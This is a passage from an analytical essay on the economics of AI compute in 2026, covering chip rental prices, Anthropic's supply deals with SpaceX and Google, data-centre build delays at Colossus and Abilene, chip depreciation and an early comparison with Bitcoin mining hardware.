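An owner has reason to take back chips it rents out once it could earn more by using them itself. For SpaceX, Grok would have to bring in more than $25 million per megawatt, about five times what the AI business earned in 2025. Google would have to make up for the lost rent and fees and any fall in the value of its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, or about $16 billion a year. If losing Google's chips cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, Google would also lose about $15 billion on its stake.

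A rival might also refuse to rent compute to the leader, even at a profit, because it feared what the leader would do with it. If only one supplier refused, it would lose the income, and Anthropic would look for chips elsewhere. A refusal would hurt Anthropic more if several large suppliers joined in, but an agreement among them would risk an antitrust case. In a severe shortage, though, even one supplier's refusal could do serious damage, because the others would have little compute to offer.

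SpaceX is the supplier that could leave Anthropic soonest. According to its prospectus, the arrangement lets it take capacity back for its own projects, and Musk wrote that the short term was SpaceX's idea. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the original terms with those Anthropic disclosed in October. The rent will rise to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Either company can give 90 days' notice once the fixed periods end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could lose the first part of the capacity by early April and the rest by the end of May.

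That would be a heavy loss. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, nearly as much as it was paying for all its compute in the third quarter. At Patel's rent of $25 million per megawatt, that would rent about 1.5 gigawatts, roughly a quarter of the capacity he expected Anthropic to have at the end of 2026. Anthropic could probably keep most of its customers for a while by taking chips away from research, but this would set back its next model.

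SpaceX also has a lot to lose. It expected its annualised revenue to reach $100 billion in December, and Anthropic would supply more than a third of that. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that other customers would easily take the capacity. It would need them quickly, though, because Hargreaves Lansdown expects SpaceX to have to raise more cash within six months.

SpaceX is therefore more likely to raise the rent than to stop renting to Anthropic. A 20% increase would cost Anthropic about $7.4 billion more a year. That exceeds its annualized third-quarter operating profit, which was about $5.7 billion excluding the donation charge.

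Longer contracts protect Anthropic better, though some of the best-known clauses protect the supplier. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* describes minimum payments that guarantee Google's income without guaranteeing that Anthropic will receive chips. The leases with Broadcom are safer for a tenant because neither side can cancel them unless the other defaults.

Anthropic is also trying to depend less on its competitors. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, other firms provide land, power and data-centre staff while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* puts the payments on one set of five-year leases at $125.2 billion before interest. Anthropic spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD so it can switch if one supplier withdraws.

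Until those plans mature, Anthropic's chip supply depends partly on its lead over rivals. They rent chips to Anthropic because it can earn more from the chips with its models than they can with theirs. If Grok or Gemini caught up, Anthropic could lose customers to these rivals, which would also have a reason to take their chips back.

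## What the compute shortage of 2026 did to prices

Suppliers could charge Anthropic more in 2026 because few of them had chips to spare. The rent for an H100 rose, although most people in the industry had expected it to fall, as the rent for an AI chip normally does when better chips come out. The same income therefore bought less compute than it would have a few months earlier.

### Rents for the same chip

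The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing capacity each month. In *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), it reported that renting an H100, one of the graphics processing units (GPUs) Nvidia sells for AI, on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. In May, Epoch AI estimated that hourly chip prices had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause.

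Prices rose faster for newer chips. In April, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) reported in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* that prices for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, had risen 48% in 60 days. The table shows three of the available price series.

| Chip | Kind of price | Earlier rent per hour | Later rent per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 | +38% |
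| B200 (Blackwell) | Market index (Ornn) | $2.31, early March 2026 | $4.95, late April 2026 | +114% |
| B300 (later Blackwell) | Market index (Liquid Compute) | $4.55, November 2025 | $7.19, November 2026 | +58% |

Tunguz links the jumps in B200 rental prices to the release of new AI models, though he shows only that the two happened at around the same time. By October, Ornn's prices had risen 160% since January for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than it had in January.

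Some measures of price barely moved. The composite index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* was $2.84 an hour for the H100 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. The index gives the most weight to hyperscalers, and cloud companies seldom change their posted prices for chips rented on demand. In a shortage they run out of chips instead, as they did with the H100 from February. Customers can't rent sold-out chips at the posted price, so contract prices are a better guide to what a lab would have paid. Contract prices had fallen a long way before they began to recover. In April 2026 an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.10 to $2.70 an hour, roughly the same as in mid-2024 and less than in early 2023.

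Large blocks of new chips cost more than any of these figures. According to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Google's contract with SpaceX covers about 110,000 Blackwell chips and works out at about $11 an hour for each chip, which he put at twice the market rate. Labs pay extra for large clusters that they can secure properly and keep busy.

Rents began to fall in the autumn. Renting a B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and 7% less in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). The American government had just announced new limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, which left Asian data centres with capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese customers. But the head of Liquid Compute, which tracks these prices, said the decline had started in October, so the new limits can't be the whole explanation.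 The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden oversupply.

Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports that SpaceX then cut the rent it charged for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic had reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them to new customers at around $5 an hour, when the market price was $6.53. Neither company confirmed the report, and Musk had said a week earlier that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts. If the report is accurate, Anthropic depended on SpaceX less than it had seemed to, since it gave up the chips before SpaceX took them back.

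### Memory, chip factories, packaging and power

An AI chip needs several scarce inputs. TSMC makes the processor in one of its most advanced factories. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed the processor with data. Packaging companies mount the processor and memory on a common base. The finished chip needs a data centre with enough power. Extra processors are useless without extra memory, so the scarcest input limits the number of working chips, and its supplier can raise prices the most.

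In early 2026 the scarce input was often memory. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of memory were about four and five times as high as a year earlier. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) had grown to 63% of the component cost of AI chips, from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Server makers then raised their prices by more than the cost of their parts had risen. Some cloud companies postponed or abandoned new data centres because servers had become too expensive, so the memory shortage reduced the supply of computing capacity as well as raising its price.

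Nvidia responded by buying further ahead. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in late April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Multiyear memory contracts account for most of the latest increase. Nvidia expects to make $118 billion of the purchases after January 2028, so it evidently doesn't expect memory to become plentiful soon. But a long contract is weaker evidence than a forecast, because Nvidia would also sign one to keep memory away from competitors.

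The shortage of factory space could last longest. An AI professor quoted by Axios describes TSMC as having almost a monopoly on the most advanced chips. Dwarkesh Patel breaks down the growth of the world's computing capacity, about threefold a year, into three parts:

1.4 (better chip technology) × 1.2 (new factories) × 1.8 (factory space taken over from other products) ≈ 3

The growth that comes from displacing phone and laptop chips will soon run out. He expects AI chips to go from 60% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre process to 86% by the end of 2027, leaving few other chips to displace. Without that displacement, capacity would grow by about 1.7 times a year. New factories can't easily make up the difference, because he expects a shortage of the machines that print the finest circuits until at least 2030.

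The packaging shortage will probably ease sooner, since packaging plants need less specialised equipment than chip factories. Nvidia has added the packaging company SPIL to its suppliers and may pay some suppliers in advance so that they can expand.

Power works differently because a data centre costs far less to run than to build. Its owner would pay double for electricity rather than leave the chips idle, but a high price doesn't help if the local grid has no capacity left. A research group at S&P Global estimates that data centres will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional capacity by the end of 2030 to house the AI servers that manufacturers are expected to ship.

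Bank of America projects that demand for AI compute will exceed supply through 2029, according to Tunguz. Nvidia also says it can't meet demand, and expects its revenue to grow by 75% in its next financial year. Nvidia and its suppliers benefit if customers expect a long shortage, because worried customers order early. The fall in rents in November is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of a long shortage, although rents mostly concern existing chips rather than the factories that make new ones.

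### How spending turns into quantity and price

Supply elasticity, written e, is the percentage by which chip output rises when the price rises by 1%. If it is constant, output is proportional to price^e. Spending is price times quantity, so it is proportional to price^(1+e). It follows that when everyone's spending doubles:

price rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1+e)), and quantity by a factor of 2^(e/(1+e))

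| Supply elasticity | Quantity after spending doubles | Price after spending doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 2 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times |
| 3 | 1.68 times | 1.19 times |

The elasticity of supply depends on how long buyers wait. Within a few months it is close to zero, because manufacturers can deliver only the chips they have already started making. Over several years it is higher, since manufacturers can build more factories. The prices of 2026 aren't enough to work out the exact figure, because better chips and factories planned years earlier were also adding to supply.

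The same formula shows how hard it would be for growth to keep accelerating across the industry. In the earlier example with a revenue elasticity of 0.7, each 1% rise in revenue had to buy at least 0.82% more compute and data. If all the labs' budgets rise together and data is as hard to expand as compute, this requires a supply elasticity of about 4.5. Chip supply is far less responsive than that in the short run.

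If all buyers pay the same price, a company's share of compute equals its share of total spending. A company that spends $130 in a market where total spending is $650 gets 20% of the compute. If it alone doubles its spending, it spends $260 out of $780 and gets 33%. If every buyer doubles its spending, the company still gets 20%, whatever happens to the price.

Supply elasticity doesn't change the company's 33% share of compute, but it does change how much of its extra compute comes from rivals rather than new supply. When only that company doubles its spending, total spending rises by 20%. If supply doesn't respond, the price also rises by 20%, and rivals lose a sixth of their compute while paying as much as before. With a supply elasticity of 3, the price rises by less than 5% and rivals lose only about 4% of their compute. A company with fast-growing revenue therefore reduces its rivals'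 compute most during a shortage, when supply responds least.

Anthropic may have gained computing power faster than its rivals in 2026. Its compute spending has been quadrupling each year, while Nvidia's data-centre sales, a rough measure of total spending, slightly more than doubled, growing by 110%. On those figures, Anthropic's share of spending nearly doubled in a year. Its share of compute probably rose by less, because it paid extra for capacity on short contracts.

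### Could compute cost ten times as much?

Dwarkesh Patel thinks compute rents could rise far above their 2026 levels. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, while the labs' compute has grown only threefold. If that continued, each unit of compute would have to earn 3.3 times as much after a year. Labs could use more of their compute to serve customers, but this would leave too little for developing new models. They could also keep more of what customers pay, but Patel thinks Anthropic already has a margin of more than 80% on its newest models, so compute costs less than $20 of every $100 it charges for them. If compute earned 3.3 times as much at the same rent, that cost would fall to $6, for a margin of 94%. He doubts competition would allow this and concludes that much of the gain would go into higher rents.

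He bases his upper figure on wages. If an H100 could do the work of a software engineer, he argues, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, or 15 times the market rate when he wrote. He also works through a case in which an H100 costs $20 an hour, about ten times that rate.

The weak point is the number of engineers this would create. If each of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 rented for $250,000 a year, the total would be $5 trillion. If the world's compute tripled in both 2026 and 2027, the total at the same rent would be $45 trillion a year, more than a third of the world economy. Not every chip would do this work, but AI would still have to earn an engineer's wage in a huge range of jobs, many of which depend on things that AI can't speed up. A company benefits from a million more programmers only if it needs the software they would write, and a new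 drug still has to be tested in people.

Patel answers that economists generally find skilled immigrants don't lower wages in the long run, because new workers also create new kinds of work. He admits this may not hold for an increase so large and sudden. It seems unlikely to hold for a workforce that triples every year.

Supply is another obstacle to a tenfold price increase. At a supply elasticity of 1, the quantity supplied would also rise tenfold, so spending would have to rise a hundredfold. Epoch AI put AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy, so a hundredfold increase would take nearly everything the world produces. Even if supply didn't respond at all, spending would have to grow tenfold. The price could rise that much more easily for the small part of compute that is not under long contract, which a newcomer would have to rent.

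High rents would also make new chips much more profitable. At $2.35 an hour, an H100 bought for $30,000 earns back its price in about 17 months, before the costs of power and buildings. At $20 an hour, it would do so in nine weeks. Anyone with access to chips would then order more, and chipmakers would have good reason to expand production or raise prices. If cost-effectiveness kept improving by 30% a year, as it does now, the same computing power would cost less than half as much to produce after three years.

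Patel compares his forecast with a 1980 bet in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich wagered that a set of metals would become more expensive over the decade. Ehrlich lost, partly because high prices led people to find more metal and use less of it. Patel thinks compute is harder than metals to produce quickly or replace, which is probably true until about 2030. The rent of the best chips could plausibly rise a lot over a year or two, but a tenfold rise in the average price of compute is implausible unless AI becomes far more useful before manufacturers have time to respond.

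### Labs or suppliers

Suppliers have earned much more from the AI boom than the labs have. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and an operating profit of $77.5 billion in the three months to October 2026. That profit was nearly three times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the third quarter, though Nvidia also sells to many other customers.

Nvidia's revenue doubled because it sold more chips and better ones. Its profits didn't come mainly from raising prices during the shortage. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8%, up from 73.4% a year earlier. Nvidia honoured the prices in existing orders even as its own costs rose, and it expects its margin to fall to 71% or 72% in the following quarter.

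Memory makers can take part of Nvidia's profit by raising their prices. As a rough estimate, Nvidia has costs of about $25 on $100 of sales. If memory made up 63% of those costs, or about $16, a 20% rise in memory prices would add about $3 and reduce Nvidia's margin from about 75% to 72%. Nvidia plans to raise its own prices in its next financial year, which would pass the cost on to cloud companies and then to the labs.

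Companies that already owned chips gained most directly from higher rents. An owner that renewed a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 an hour instead of $1.70 earned about $5,700 more per chip over the year. Owners that had rented out their chips on five-year contracts earned nothing extra, because their customers kept paying the old price. Nvidia is now seeking part of these gains too, through $32 billion of agreements with smaller cloud companies that give it a share of rents above a guaranteed minimum.

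How much of its revenue a lab keeps also depends on how far ahead it is. If the best lab earns $5 from an hour on a chip, the next best earns $3, and there are too few chips for both, the best lab can outbid its rival by paying just over $3 and keep nearly $2. If the rival improves and earns $4.50, the rent rises to that level and the leader keeps only 50 cents, even though its model is as good as before. Competition between labs therefore benefits chip owners during a shortage. When chips are plentiful, rents fall towards the cost of providing the chips, and customers get more of the benefit through lower prices.

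Dwarkesh Patel points out that expensive compute could increase the value of a technical lead. If the best model does a job in one hour on a chip and a weaker model needs two, the difference is worth $2 when chips rent for $2 an hour and $20 when they rent for $20. At the higher rent, the better lab could charge up to $20 more for the job. This would strengthen the loop for a leader with a more efficient model, but only until a rival matches it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the labs can charge, but their users still need chips. These models may therefore reduce the labs' income without reducing the suppliers' income.

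### When the highest bid doesn't win

Suppliers promise most of their output long before they make it, contrary to the spending-share rule's assumption that buyers can bid for every chip. Axios reports that Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon order Nvidia chips years in advance, and Nvidia in turn reserves memory, packaging and factory capacity from its own suppliers. When a lab's revenue suddenly jumps, other companies have already reserved much of the next year's production.

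The rental market was also short of capacity in spring 2026. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. The labs dominate contracts of four and five years, each often covering tens of thousands of chips. They were also renewing their leases on older H100s, so those chips didn't return to the market. When SemiAnalysis asked cloud companies for just 64 H100s or H200s, half had none left. Smaller labs began offering to pay more than 20% of a long contract in advance.

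In early September, a customer in China offered 100,000 yuan a month for each H100 server and still found none available, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*. The offer was higher than the highest price listed later that month, 87,000 yuan.

Suppliers may also turn down paying customers for legal or political reasons. A rack of B300s that sold for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly fetched $2.8 million on China's black market, where American export rules keep it scarce. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Nvidia told cloud companies to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers, although Nvidia has not confirmed this.

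A supplier might earn more during a shortage by selling to the highest bidder each month, but a memory maker deciding whether to build a factory needs orders that will last through the next fall in prices. Prepayments help the memory maker pay for construction and protect it if the customer later backs out. Nvidia also has a financial reason to keep OpenAI supplied. It has offered up to $105 billion of credit support for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI, and would lose money if OpenAI could no longer pay its rent there.

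Long contracts make it harder to turn a sudden rise in income into a larger share of compute. In the earlier market of 650 units at $1 each, suppose supply is fixed and only 65 units are free of long contracts. The company holds 130 units on a lease, and rivals rent the 65 free ones. If the company spends another $130 on the free units while rivals keep bidding $65, the price of a free unit triples to $3, and the company gets 43 of them. Doubling its spending raises its share from 20% to only 27%, compared with 33% if every unit had been for sale.

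## The delay between money and working chips at Colossus and Abilene

A lab that outbids its rivals for chips still needs a building, power and cooling before it can earn anything from them. xAI and the developer Crusoe handled this delay differently in two large projects that began within six weeks of each other in spring 2024. xAI put its Colossus computer into a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and relied partly on temporary power. At Abilene, Texas, Crusoe put up eight buildings on open land, and Oracle fills them with chips for OpenAI. Abilene was the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion building programme by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank.

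The dates and capacities below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, and are based on satellite images, permits and company statements. The power figures exclude cooling. Epoch AI expects such power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

| Site | Date | H100-equivalents | Power | Days since work began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | 11 August 2024 | 25,000 | 35 MW | 109 |
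| Colossus | 2 September 2024 | 100,000 | 139 MW | 131 |
| Colossus | 17 February 2025 | 200,000 | 278 MW | 299 |
| Colossus | 22 July 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW | 454 |
| Colossus | 17 September 2025 | 209,000 | 268 MW | 511 |
| Colossus | 7 November 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW | 562 |
| Abilene | 26 September 2025 | 127,000 | 103 MW | 483 |
| Abilene | 24 December 2025 | 255,000 | 206 MW | 572 |
| Abilene | 23 May 2026 | 509,000 | 412 MW | 722 |
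| Abilene | 10 September 2026 | 764,000 | 618 MW | 832 |
| Abilene | 1 November 2026 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 884 |

### An old factory in Memphis

Musk chose Memphis in about a week, according to a Forbes account cited in Wikipedia's *Colossus (supercomputer)*, and finalized the decision in March 2024. Work on the former Electrolux appliance factory began in April. In early September, Fortune (2024) quoted Musk's announcement that 100,000 H100s were online and that the job had taken 122 days "from start to finish", which puts the start in early May. The project took between five and six months from the March decision, still far less than the 24 months that others had quoted to xAI, according to the company's *Our gigafactory of compute*.

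xAI also claims to have doubled the site in 92 days. By Epoch AI's dates, the second 100,000 chips arrived 168 days after the first, so xAI probably counted from the start of the expansion work.

Permanent power and cooling took longer to install than the chips. The second substation was still unconnected in March 2025, and so was the third that autumn. xAI used gas turbines in the meantime. It received a permit for them in July 2025, almost a year after the first chips started running, and the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, appealed against the permit. In September xAI removed some of the old chillers before the new cooling towers were ready. Epoch AI estimates that this cut the site's capacity by about a quarter for seven weeks, an inference from the cooling equipment visible from above.

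Other records set by Musk's companies are hard to compare because they are measured to different end points. SpaceX's prospectus gives 91 days for the first part of Colossus 2, against an industry norm of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site, according to *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*. But Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that six months passed between the purchase of the warehouse and the first 200 megawatts. SemiAnalysis pointed out that xAI still had to raise the money for many of the chips at that point. The latest record, described in *83 дня вместо нескольких лет* (2026), is for a site near SpaceX's Starbase in Texas that went from bare land to several large buildings in 83 days, though no chips are running there yet.

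### Open land in Texas

Crusoe began clearing land at Abilene on 31 May 2024, and the first building was fully running 16 months later. Oracle's *Abilene, Texas Data Center* says AI work started less than a year after construction began. Both can be right, because Crusoe didn't begin putting up the first two buildings until September 2024, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, and Oracle delivered the first racks in June 2025.

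To avoid waiting for the grid, Crusoe decided to build a gas power plant on the site. Texas approved its permit for 360 megawatts in six days. The wait for ordinary power station gas turbines was up to seven years, so Crusoe bought turbines derived from jet engines.

The first two buildings at Abilene went up faster than any others that Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, had measured. Trouble with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter. Crusoe started the third and fourth buildings in March 2025 and planned to finish them a year later. Epoch AI thinks they were running by late May 2026, but Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, says they were still not online in June.

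Outsiders can misjudge this last stage because a finished building looks the same from above whether or not its chips work. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed four buildings as operational and forecast that all eight would be by the end of September. Epoch AI later concluded that only two had been running in April. Oracle confirmed in September that six were operational but gave no date for the last two, so the figure of a million H100-equivalents in November is a projection based on the earlier buildings.

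The old factory gave xAI a large advantage at first. Colossus reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in 131 days, while Abilene took 483 days to reach 127,000. By about 250,000 H100-equivalents, the difference had shrunk to about four months, because xAI had run into the same shortages of power and cooling. Abilene then grew to several times the size of Colossus 1, and xAI needed a second site to keep expanding.

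Generating power on site was not necessarily faster than using the grid. Amazon began a campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, around the same time as Abilene and ran it on grid power. Cleanview estimates that the campus passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had a fifth as much.

On-site power is also expensive. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, compared with $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical building without chips. The extra $8 billion to $10 billion is about what Anthropic earns from a gigawatt in six months, averaged over its whole fleet. Much of that revenue goes on rent and other costs, so the gas plant would have to get a lab's data centre running well over six months sooner to pay for itself.

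### From a few weeks to seven years

A buyer's wait depends on how much of the work somebody else has already done.

| What the buyer is waiting for | Delay |
|---|---|
| Access to a data centre that is already running | Less than a month (Anthropic at Colossus 1) |
| Installation of delivered chips | About three months in early 2025, weeks by late 2025 (CoreWeave) |
| Fitting out a building after its roof is finished | About five months |
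| A new chip factory | 1.6 to 2.2 years |
| A new site with one gigawatt running | 2 to 2.5 years |
| A grid connection in Northern Virginia | Up to seven years |

CoreWeave's figures, as reported by Epoch AI, cover the time between receiving hardware and earning money from it. The time between a chip's sale and its first use can be longer, because Nvidia may book a sale when a server maker takes the chip, before a cloud company has it. Epoch AI's estimates of lab compute therefore assume a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with one quarter as the middle value.

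The five months for fitting out a building is Epoch AI's default of 150 days, which it uses when it has no better evidence. This covers interior work, racks and networking, and Epoch AI extends it if power or cooling equipment is missing. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives the median time for a gigawatt site, counted from when the land is cleared. Most of the other Stargate sites are due at the end of 2028.

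Some of these waits overlap. A developer can apply for a grid connection while it clears land, and Nvidia can make chips while the data centre is being built, so the total delay depends mostly on the slowest step. Grid connections in Northern Virginia used to take two years. Ohio's largest utility stopped accepting requests from data centres for a time. New memory production lines also need factories and specialised machines.

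Permits can hold up a site that has money, chips and a source of power. Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus in New Mexico, plans to run on 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells. The state's land office blocked the pipeline meant to supply their gas in March 2026, and the campus was still waiting for an air permit that autumn. In September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which protects Oracle under the contract if events outside its control keep the site from opening in 2028. Oracle said the notice doesn't by itself establish a delay, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Data Center Delays Raise New Questions For ORCL, BE And APLD*.

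### What delay does to growth

Suppose a company's income is proportional to the compute it runs, and it spends a fixed part of that income on more. If chips take L years to start working, the income behind today's new chips came from the smaller fleet of L years ago:

compute added per year today = a × compute running L years ago

Here a is the growth rate the company would have without any delay. If compute grows steadily at rate g, the fleet of L years ago was e^(−gL) times today's, where e is about 2.718. Dividing both sides by today's compute gives:

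g = a × e^(−gL)

Both rates are continuous, so a company that quadruples its compute in a year has a rate of 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. With a one-year delay, the solution is 0.69, which means compute doubles every year. This is consistent because last year's fleet was half the size of today's, so it pays for only half of the 1.39 growth rate, or 0.69.

| Delay | Loop that would grow 4x a year | Loop that would grow 8x a year |
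|---|---|---|
| None | 4x | 8x |
| Three months | 2.9x | 4.3x |
| Six months | 2.4x | 3.2x |
| One year | 2x | 2.4x |
| Two years | 1.7x | 1.8x |

Delay slows fast-growing loops far more than slow ones. A loop that would grow by 30% a year still grows by about 24% with a one-year delay, which helps explain why Erdil and Besiroglu found that late investments did little harm in their model of a whole economy. For a loop growing as fast as those of the frontier labs, the same delay halves the factor by which it grows each year.

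The delay also makes it much harder for one lab to increase its lead over another. Without a delay, the 8x lab would double its lead in compute over the 4x lab every year. If both have to wait a year for chips, the lead grows by only about 19% a year. The weaker lab could stop the lead from growing by cutting its own delay to six months, because both labs would then grow 2.4 times a year. Building faster can therefore help a lab as much as having a considerably better model.

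If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a lab whose reinvested revenue would quadruple its compute each year if there were no delay gains share only if its new chips start working within about five and a half months. CoreWeave's installation times are short enough, but developing a new site takes longer, so a lab that paid for new sites only out of past income would lose share.

The formula leaves out chip wear and price changes. If chips wear out at a yearly rate w, the equation becomes g = a × e^(−gL) − w. At the 30% rate assumed in *GATE*, the 4x loop with a one-year delay grows 1.7-fold a year instead of doubling. Higher chip prices or lower prices for AI work would reduce a.

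Outside money speeds up growth. If investors matched every dollar the company spent from its income, the value of a would double, and the 4x loop with a one-year delay would grow about 2.7 times a year. The delay may also lengthen as a company grows, because a small order can fit into an existing building, while a very large one needs new power stations and perhaps new chip factories.

### Getting compute before the income arrives

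The quickest way to shorten the delay is to lease a site that is already running. Anthropic announced its agreement for Colossus 1 on 6 May 2026 and expected to have more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 chips within the month. xAI had needed 15 months to build that much. Such a lease moves existing compute between companies without adding to the world's total, so it can help one lab gain share but can't speed up the whole industry. It also requires an owner willing to give up a finished site, and few owners have 300 megawatts to spare.

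Somebody has to pay for new sites during construction. Oracle's capital expenditure was $28.45 billion in the three months to August 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Customers' prepayments covered more than a third of that, leaving Oracle to find $17.97 billion. Oracle still spent $5.4 billion more than its operations brought in, and it sold $20 billion of new shares during the quarter. Some customers now bring their own hardware, so Oracle doesn't have to buy the chips, but those customers need the money sooner.

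A lab can also base its compute orders on the income it expects when the chips arrive. If chips take a year to arrive and the lab correctly predicts next year's income, its orders match the larger fleet it will have by then, and the delay no longer slows its growth. Anthropic and OpenAI both order ahead in roughly this way. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff in 2026 that ordering early had given the company "a real structural advantage" over Anthropic. That advantage depends on OpenAI's sites opening on time, and the delays at Abilene suggest that some won't.

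Signed contracts are a poor measure of compute for the same reason. Applied Digital, a data-centre developer, had leases worth about $36.2 billion by the end of May 2026, but it received $99.8 million in basic rent from AI data centres in the financial year that ended that month.

### Chips ordered on a wrong forecast

Suppose a company has $10 billion of revenue, expects $40 billion next year, and plans to spend 60% of that on compute. It orders $24 billion worth. If revenue only doubles, to $20 billion, the compute bill is 120% of revenue, and investors have to cover the $4 billion shortfall along with every other cost. If the company had waited for the income before ordering, it would have avoided the loss, but it would have had far too little compute if revenue had quadrupled.

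The error is more expensive with chips than with most equipment because chips lose value quickly. Companies usually spread the cost of a chip over five or six years in their accounts. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Kshirsagar argued in October 2025 that the useful life was only one to three years, because chips wear out under heavy use and better ones soon replace them. If $40 billion of hardware lasts three years, it costs about $13 billion a year. Accounts that spread the cost over six years show less than $7 billion a year, so profits look higher than they are.

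So far the evidence is mostly against such a short life. The estimate for physical wear came from one unnamed architect at Google. Oracle said in September 2026 that it had renewed or resold all the GPUs whose contracts ended that quarter, at 20% higher prices, and that most of them were at least four years old. But this was during the shortage, when customers would take almost any working chip.

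The rate of improvement gives a rough idea of how quickly chips would lose value in a calmer market. If each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, matching a $30,000 chip would cost about $23,000 after one year, $13,700 after three and $8,100 after five. Spreading the original cost evenly over six years would value the chip at $25,000, $15,000 and $5,000 at the same points. Six years is therefore a reasonable assumption if the chip lasts that long and demand holds up. An old chip would normally sell for less than these replacement prices, though, because it uses more electricity for the same work and has fewer years left.

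By the same arithmetic, a $30,000 chip that sits idle for six months because a substation is late loses about $3,700 of its value. The owner also misses out on about $10,300 in rent, at the March 2026 H100 rate of $2.35 an hour. If customers are waiting for the chips, it is therefore worth paying a good deal for temporary power, as xAI did.

Kshirsagar compares the financing of AI with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers lent their customers money to buy their products. Between 2000 and 2003, 47 American local phone companies went bankrupt, and the equipment maker Lucent wrote off $3.5 billion of customer loans. Buyers of the failed companies' fibre-optic cables could use them for decades. Kshirsagar doubts that cheap second-hand chips would help newcomers in the same way, because established companies would already be using better ones. But a lab with cash left after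 a slump could buy or rent the older chips to serve its customers and keep its newest chips for training. Its share of computing power might then grow even as its revenue fell, if its rivals had to cut back more.

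## Bitcoin mining as an earlier race to reinvest income in hardware

Bitcoin miners have spent their income on purpose-built chips since 2013, so they faced late deliveries, hardware that quickly became outdated and sudden falls in revenue long before AI labs did. Bitcoin is a digital currency that keeps its transactions in a shared public record. About every ten minutes, one miner adds a batch of transactions to the record and receives a fixed number of new coins, plus fees from users. Miners compete for this reward by making random guesses at the answer to a puzzle, so a miner with 1% of the world's guessing power (the hash rate) gets about 1% of the new coins.

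When miners add computers, Bitcoin's software makes the puzzle harder, so a solution still takes about ten minutes. If one of a hundred equal miners doubles its power, its share of the rewards rises from 1% to almost 2%. If all of them double their power, each still gets 1% and has paid for twice as many machines.

### From home computers to purpose-built chips

The first miners used the ordinary processors in their home computers. Software for mining on graphics cards became public in October 2010, according to The Next Web (2018). Some miners later bought chips whose circuits they could reprogram. Gizmodo's *Digital Drills* describes a $2,000 machine of this kind from January 2013. A month later, the manufacturer Avalon released a cheaper machine with 60 times the power.

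Avalon's machine used an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip that can do only one job. Arnosti and Weinberg (2022) point out in *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly* that mining ASICs use about a thousandth as much energy per guess as graphics cards. Princeton CITP's *Bitcoin grows up, gets its own hardware* calculated that about 300 Avalon machines would exceed the computing power of the entire network at the time. The blogger mrb puts the price of second-batch machines at $1,500 each, so 300 of them, about half of the enlarged network, would have cost about $450,000.

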